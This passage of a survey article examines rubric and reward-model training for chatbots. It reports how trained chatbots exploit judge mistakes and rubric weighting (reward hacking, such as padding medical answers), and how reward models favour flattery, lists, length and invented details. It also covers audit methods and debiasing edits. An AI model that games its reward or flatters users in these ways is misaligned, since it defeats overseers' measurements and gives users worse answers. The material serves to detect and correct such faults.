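| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21% | 19–28% |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly approved only about 10% of all medical criteria. The later figures are much higher because they count only newly satisfied criteria, where the effects of training on the judge's mistakes appear. The three checkers can also be wrong, but requiring them all to agree makes the estimate conservative.

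The researchers sorted more than 53,000 of these mistakes into three groups. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as telling the user to unplug the laptop but not to switch it off. In 35%, the judge accepted something the answer only implied. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. Narrower wording might prevent some of these mistakes, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges.

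This complicates the result from *Rubrics as Rewards*, which used GPT-4o-mini both as the judge in training and to grade HealthBench answers. Some of the measured gain could come from exploiting the judge, though probably not all of it. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with GPT-4o-mini, HealthBench performance did improve at first, but a quarter of the gain had disappeared by step 450. With the stronger judge, performance kept improving until the end of training.

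They also found a way to tell when to stop training without using better judges. They put the rubric in the chatbot's instructions, sampled answers, and measured how likely the chatbot was to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rose as the chatbot learned to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four runs, it peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the checkers' scores, while the score from the training judge kept rising almost to the end.

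### When the rubric itself is incomplete

A stronger judge can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. Even with the stronger judge, evaluators that used the rubric preferred the trained chatbot, while evaluators that didn't use it preferred the untrained one. The trained chatbot's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured a similar reversal in medical advice. It trained small language models on rubrics and scored them on two sets of criteria. One set resembled the training rubrics and mainly measured how much an answer covered. Doctors wrote the other set, which was not used in training and measured whether the answer was appropriate for the user, for instance whether it clearly stated an urgent referral.

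| Model with 4 billion parameters | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria (ProRubric) | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When told only "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the weighted sum replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria. Making answers 42% shorter left appropriateness unchanged, so length alone didn't cause the failure. The weighted sum let the model make up for missing a critical decision by adding easy advice.

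This incentive was measurable before any training. Adding the name of a relevant item to an answer, without analysing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A developer could check a new rubric before training by making the same edits to a few hundred answers.

Whether rubric training hurt the model depended on the subject. In medicine, two judges with no rubric preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of comparisons. In writing, they preferred it in 0% and 1%, so rubric training clearly helped.

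### Repairing the rubric

ProRubric, the method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, puts criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose the first two criteria for the coffee spill form one group, worth 1.7, and the third forms another, worth 0.3. An answer that leaves out switching off the power but meets the other two criteria would score 0.50 with a weighted sum and 0.15 with groups.

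With grouping alone, the long answer would still score 1.00 against the short answer's 0.85, because it meets all three criteria. ProRubric therefore also writes a condition under which each group fails, such as delaying urgent care. With that condition, the long answer drops to 0.15 while the short one stays at 0.85. The condition states the missing feature in words, so a person or a language model still has to think of it.

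Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The full method raised appropriateness by 10.8 points over the weighted sum, but the score was still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The untrained model's answers were cautious and met few of the coverage criteria, so the gap is partly a trade-off between appropriateness and coverage.

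Other repairs change the rubric before or during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects and corrects them before training. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights criteria in response to the chatbot's errors, while trying to preserve the original rubric's intent. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at every step, so the chatbot can't tailor its answers to one fixed list. This may make the judge's mistakes harder to exploit, but it can't add a quality that the full list lacks.

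### Whose view of what matters?

Language models are most useful when the missing concern is common. Avoiding a laptop after seeing someone avoid a drill takes general knowledge about electronics, which a few demonstrations can't supply. Language models are less useful for personal concerns. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* acknowledges that its method, ALGAE, works only when the language model's predictions match what the person wants. For example, an owner might want her mug close to the laptop, while most text about coffee and electronics would suggest keeping them apart.

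Model-written rubrics also have blind spots, which may include values inherited from pretraining. Chen and colleagues describe a study of 1,147 difficult comparisons in which model-written rubrics emphasised format and length and neglected safety limits and whether a task was possible. Replacing them with human-written rubrics improved judges' accuracy by an average of 27%. Gunjal and colleagues found little difference between the two kinds of rubric, but their language models had reference answers to work from, and the comparisons in the other study were chosen for their difficulty. Language models may be good at turning an expert's answer into criteria but not at deciding what an expert would care about.

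Human-written criteria aren't always enough either, because people can recognise quality that they can't fully describe. In a study of legal work covered by the same survey, rubric scores correlated at only 0.15 with the correct ranking of answers, compared with 0.91 for direct comparisons.

Written features are still easier to correct than the unnamed outputs of a neural network. If a rubric doesn't mention tables, a screen-reader user can add a sentence about them without first comparing hundreds of pairs of answers. She would then need to check the judge's decisions on some real answers, because the reward depends on how the judge applies her sentence.

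## How can learned features be checked for biases of their own?

The features inside a neural network have no names, so they can't be read the way a rubric can. Checking them requires a standard for good features. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) proposes as a standard that the features a person uses should be easy to work out from the features the robot has learned.

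### A standard for learned features

They start from four requirements. A representation should capture everything that matters to the person, leave out what doesn't matter, take people little effort to teach, and be possible to explain. Write φ_R for the robot's features and φ_H for the person's, each computed from what that party observes in state s. Their alignment is

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σₛ ‖Fᵀφ_R(s) − φ_H(s)‖² − λ·dim(φ_R).

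The matrix F estimates each of the person's features as a weighted sum of the robot's, and the first term is the error that remains with the best possible F. The second term adds a penalty of λ for every feature the robot has, which discourages irrelevant ones. F has to be linear because a simple map can be learned from few human answers. Explainability has no term of its own. Bobu and colleagues argue that it takes almost no extra work once the robot can translate its features into the person's.

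Suppose the coffee cup's owner uses two features, distance d and uprightness u. Each is either −1 or +1, all four combinations occur once, and λ is 0.5.

| Robot's features | Error | Size penalty | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| d and u | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| d + u and d − u | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| d, u and the cup's colour | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| d | 4 | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| d + u | 4 | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| u and d × u | 4 | 1 | −5 |

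The mixtures in the second row would mean nothing to the owner, but they score as well as her own features. The pair in the last row also contains all the information, since multiplying the two numbers gives d, but no weighted sum of them does.

The formula applies the same penalty for every extra feature, whether the feature is harmless or happens to predict people's choices in the training data. It also does not include the weights. A robot with the features in the third row could still learn a reward that favours red cups.

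A bigger difficulty is that nobody can observe φ_H. The SIRL experiments could measure this kind of error because the researchers had chosen the simulated people's features. Bobu and colleagues suggest asking people to label examples with their own feature values, but acknowledge that they have no practical solution to the full problem. For chatbots, researchers therefore tend to check the narrower question of whether a reward model's score depends on things that most people think shouldn't matter.

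### Changing one property of an answer

A counterfactual audit rewrites an answer to change only one property, then compares the reward model's scores for the two versions. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. A language model that rewrites an answer also makes accidental changes, such as clumsy wording. They had the model rewrite each altered answer to undo the intended change, then compared the two rewrites, so that both had the same kinds of accidental change. Three people judged each pair.

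The four reward models in the study chose the answer with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier answer 60.1% of the time. A strong preference isn't necessarily a bias. People liked the lists too, so the models disagreed with the human majority on only 12.6% of those pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. The reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, which was about 50% of the time, but chatbots acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time.

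Some of these preferences can be traced to the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, when only one answer contained a list, people picked it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was only 54.4%, so the reward models seem to have turned a slight human preference for jargon into a strong one.

In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models, four of them recent and highly ranked. To measure length bias, they used maths questions with a correct answer of about 170 words, a padded version of about 480 words, and a wrong answer about as long as the unpadded one. A model without length bias would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often with or without padding. The oldest model favoured padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, had the opposite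 bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with an expression of doubt. When the correct answer began with such an expression, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. To test for flattery, Fein and colleagues took questions that each model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

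### Searching for biases nobody has thought of

These audits cover only the properties someone chose to test, and only on the questions they used. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) shows how much the questions matter. The table gives the average change in score when an answer gains a property, for one of the newer models that Fein and colleagues also tested.

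| Property added | Varied questions | Requests for how-to guides |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +0.39 | +1.04 |
| List | +0.02 | +2.30 |
| Exclamation | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| Emoji | −2.20 | −1.48 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 2.30 means a 91% chance of being preferred. An auditor who used only the varied questions would have concluded that lists had no effect.

Wang and colleagues also automated the choice of what to test. A language model reads a set of answers with their scores and suggests properties that might explain the high scores. Other language models edit answers to add or remove each property. The search keeps properties that the reward model favors and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, disfavors, then tries variations on them.

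The search found that the reward model often gave higher scores to answers about politics if they had three spaces between words. The search found this by chance, because one of the sampled answers contained a typo. Following another lead from the search, the researchers found that adding invented details to answers about made-up events raised the score by 2.52 on average, though the judge preferred the detailed version only 16% of the time. Of 17 biases that passed the earlier checks, 10 held up on new questions.

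A search like this can't detect a bias that the judge shares with the reward model. Flattery could be one such bias, given how strongly the chatbot judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study favored it.

A plausible explanation of a score can also be wrong. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) tested each explanation by adding the behaviour it cites to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise that answer's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower that one's. GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests 35–38% of the time, and those from explainers trained on the results of such tests passed 38–48% of the time. Poor rewriting of the answers may have caused some of the failures, but a developer still shouldn't trust an explanation without testing it.

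### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model for text usually starts as a pre-trained language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined what it keeps from its pretraining. They had ten leading reward models score every word or word piece in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some were built on Meta's Llama and the others on Google's Gemma.

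The researchers used 27 versions of the question about the greatest thing and 27 of the question about the worst. For the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers included five relationship words and no achievement words for Gemma, compared with 3.7 relationship words and 2.3 achievement words for Llama. The underlying language models already differed in the same way before preference training.

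Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Mitigating it seemed to require roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even that many did not close the gap between either model and one based on Alibaba's Qwen. Two existing reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method was designed to preserve more of the base model.

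The experiment shows that checking the preference data isn't enough, because the reward models differed even when the data were the same. Some of the values a reward model starts with come from the base model its designer chooses. One-word answers are far from ordinary conversation, though, and there is no correct ranking of love and freedom.

### Extracting readable features

Researchers can also look for features in the preference data without guessing them in advance. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a dense list of numbers into one that is mostly zeros and then reconstructs the original from it. Because only a few entries can be nonzero at once, each tends to represent a single recognisable property.

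They start with embeddings e_A and e_B, which represent the meaning of two answers. The autoencoder computes

z = TopK(W(e_A − e_B) + b), and reconstructs e_A − e_B as Vz,

where W, b and V are learned and TopK sets all but the largest entries to zero. In their set-up, z has 32 entries, of which about four are active for any pair. A language model reads five pairs in which an entry is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the answers. Another language model then applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard it if it doesn't predict the entry's value. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each feature affects people's choices when length is held constant.

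The researchers applied this to seven datasets. The table shows some of the features they found and how much each changed an answer's chance of winning.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14% |
| PRISM | Won't express opinions on controversial topics | −14% |
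| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% |

The Chatbot Arena result is worrying because the refused requests were often harmful, and voters preferred the answer that complied. A developer who mixes this data with Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset is therefore training on conflicting preferences about safety.

The features achieved 67% of a neural reward model's improvement over random guessing at predicting people's choices. When people had explained their choices in writing, at least one active feature matched the explanation in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

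These effects are correlations, and a feature's name can suggest the wrong reason for them. In the Community Alignment result, the examples suggest that annotators disliked answers that brought up sustainability when it was irrelevant. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, because three quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic everywhere.

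The method also can't detect a property that never differs between the two answers in a pair. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers because embeddings are unlikely to represent correctness. Since they analyse the data rather than a trained reward model, they would miss values that a reward model inherits from its base model.

Other researchers examine the reward model's internal features. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into the model and uses GPT-4o to name each feature from the texts that activate it. One feature responds to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect, and another to calculations and programming.

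Another approach is to choose a concept, collect texts with and without it, and use the difference between their embeddings as the concept's direction. Eldagla and colleagues found that this direction depended on which language model had written the texts. This effect was larger than the alignments between concepts and rewards they were trying to measure. A probe for flattery may therefore partly detect one language model's way of writing flattery.

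### Are hand-crafted features easier to audit?

An auditor can see from a hand-crafted list that the robot arm carrying coffee has no feature for the laptop, but only if the auditor thinks to look for one. Feature names can also mislead. For example, the vocabulary measure in the French chatbot votes turned out to depend heavily on length.

A learned representation may include a feature for the laptop even if no designer thought of one, but someone has to probe the representation to find out. A failed probe is weak evidence that the feature is absent, because the network may represent it in a form the probe can't detect. Even if the probe finds the feature, the reward may not use it, so researchers also need to test whether changing the feature changes the score.

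Extracted features offer some of the advantages of both hand-crafted and learned features. On Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues gave each annotator a personal weight on one named feature, paragraphs versus lists, and kept everything else the same. This improved predictions slightly, whereas Eldagla and colleagues had found no benefit from unnamed personal directions on the same dataset. A developer can also use this method to personalise formatting but not politics.

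### Does removing a bias help?

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove biases with extra training data. They rewrote rejected answers to contain more of an unwanted property, kept them labelled as rejected, and trained the reward models further on them. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had not favoured lists or flattery more than people did, so the extra training made them penalise both too heavily. The newer models that penalise long answers were probably overcorrected in a similar way.

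Editing the trained model is cheaper. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, leave the representation alone and change only the weights w in the final layer:

w′ = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C,

where C is the direction in the representation that varies with an unwanted property, and λ sets the strength of the edit. At λ = 1, the reward no longer changes along C. Fein and colleagues remove the direction from the representation instead, which has the same effect on a linear reward.

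Suppose the final layer has one input for quality and one for length, with weights of 2 and 1. If C is (0, 1), the edit gives weights of 2 and 0, as intended. But if longer answers tended to be better in the data used to find C, C might be (0.6, 0.8), and the edit would give weights of 0.8 and −0.6. Quality would lose more than half its weight, and the model would penalise length.

This kind of overlap may explain why such edits work for some biases and not others. Fein and colleagues reduced biases about length, expressions of doubt and the position of an answer, while average accuracy on a general benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. They could not do the same for flattery, because edits that made a model less likely to agree with a mistaken user also made it less likely to agree with a correct one, or had other drawbacks.

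The same edit can also help one model and harm another. An edit meant to reduce overconfidence raised the correlation between stated confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Correcting several biases together adds more settings to tune. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adjusts individual neurons for five biases at once, and chooses among 16,807 combinations of settings using 500 examples. With so many combinations, the one that scores best may do so partly by chance.

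Liu and colleagues choose which edits to apply by measuring how strongly scores vary with each property in a new dataset, which doesn't require knowing which answers people preferred. The edits raised average accuracy across five reward models by 18.0 percentage points on Chatbot Arena comparisons in which style conflicts with people's choices, and by 8.3 and 6.9 points on two other bias tests. The largest gain took one model from 20.3% to 56.1%, still not much above the 50% expected from guessing.

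Higher accuracy on such tests doesn't guarantee better behaviour, as Tien and colleagues' robots showed. But when Liu and colleagues trained two small chatbots with an edited reward model, the chatbots did become less wordy and less flattering, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of their answers about the same. Fein and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to maths problems, and removing the length direction raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. The edits seem to reduce the targeted faults without making answers much better overall.

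Movva and colleagues instead corrected the data. They reversed the labels on up to 1,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons in which voters had most clearly preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. A reward model trained on the corrected data scored 46.2% on a safety test, up from 8.9%, with no measurable change in its other abilities. Guessing would score 25%. The correction required the researchers to decide that those voters were wrong, and a developer could just as easily use the same procedure to remove a preference they dislike.

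None of these studies settles whether removing one bias leads a chatbot to exploit another. They mostly measure general ability and the biases they targeted, so a new fault could go unnoticed. A more direct test would be to train a chatbot on the corrected reward model, then repeat Wang and colleagues' open-ended search with the chatbot's new answers among the samples.
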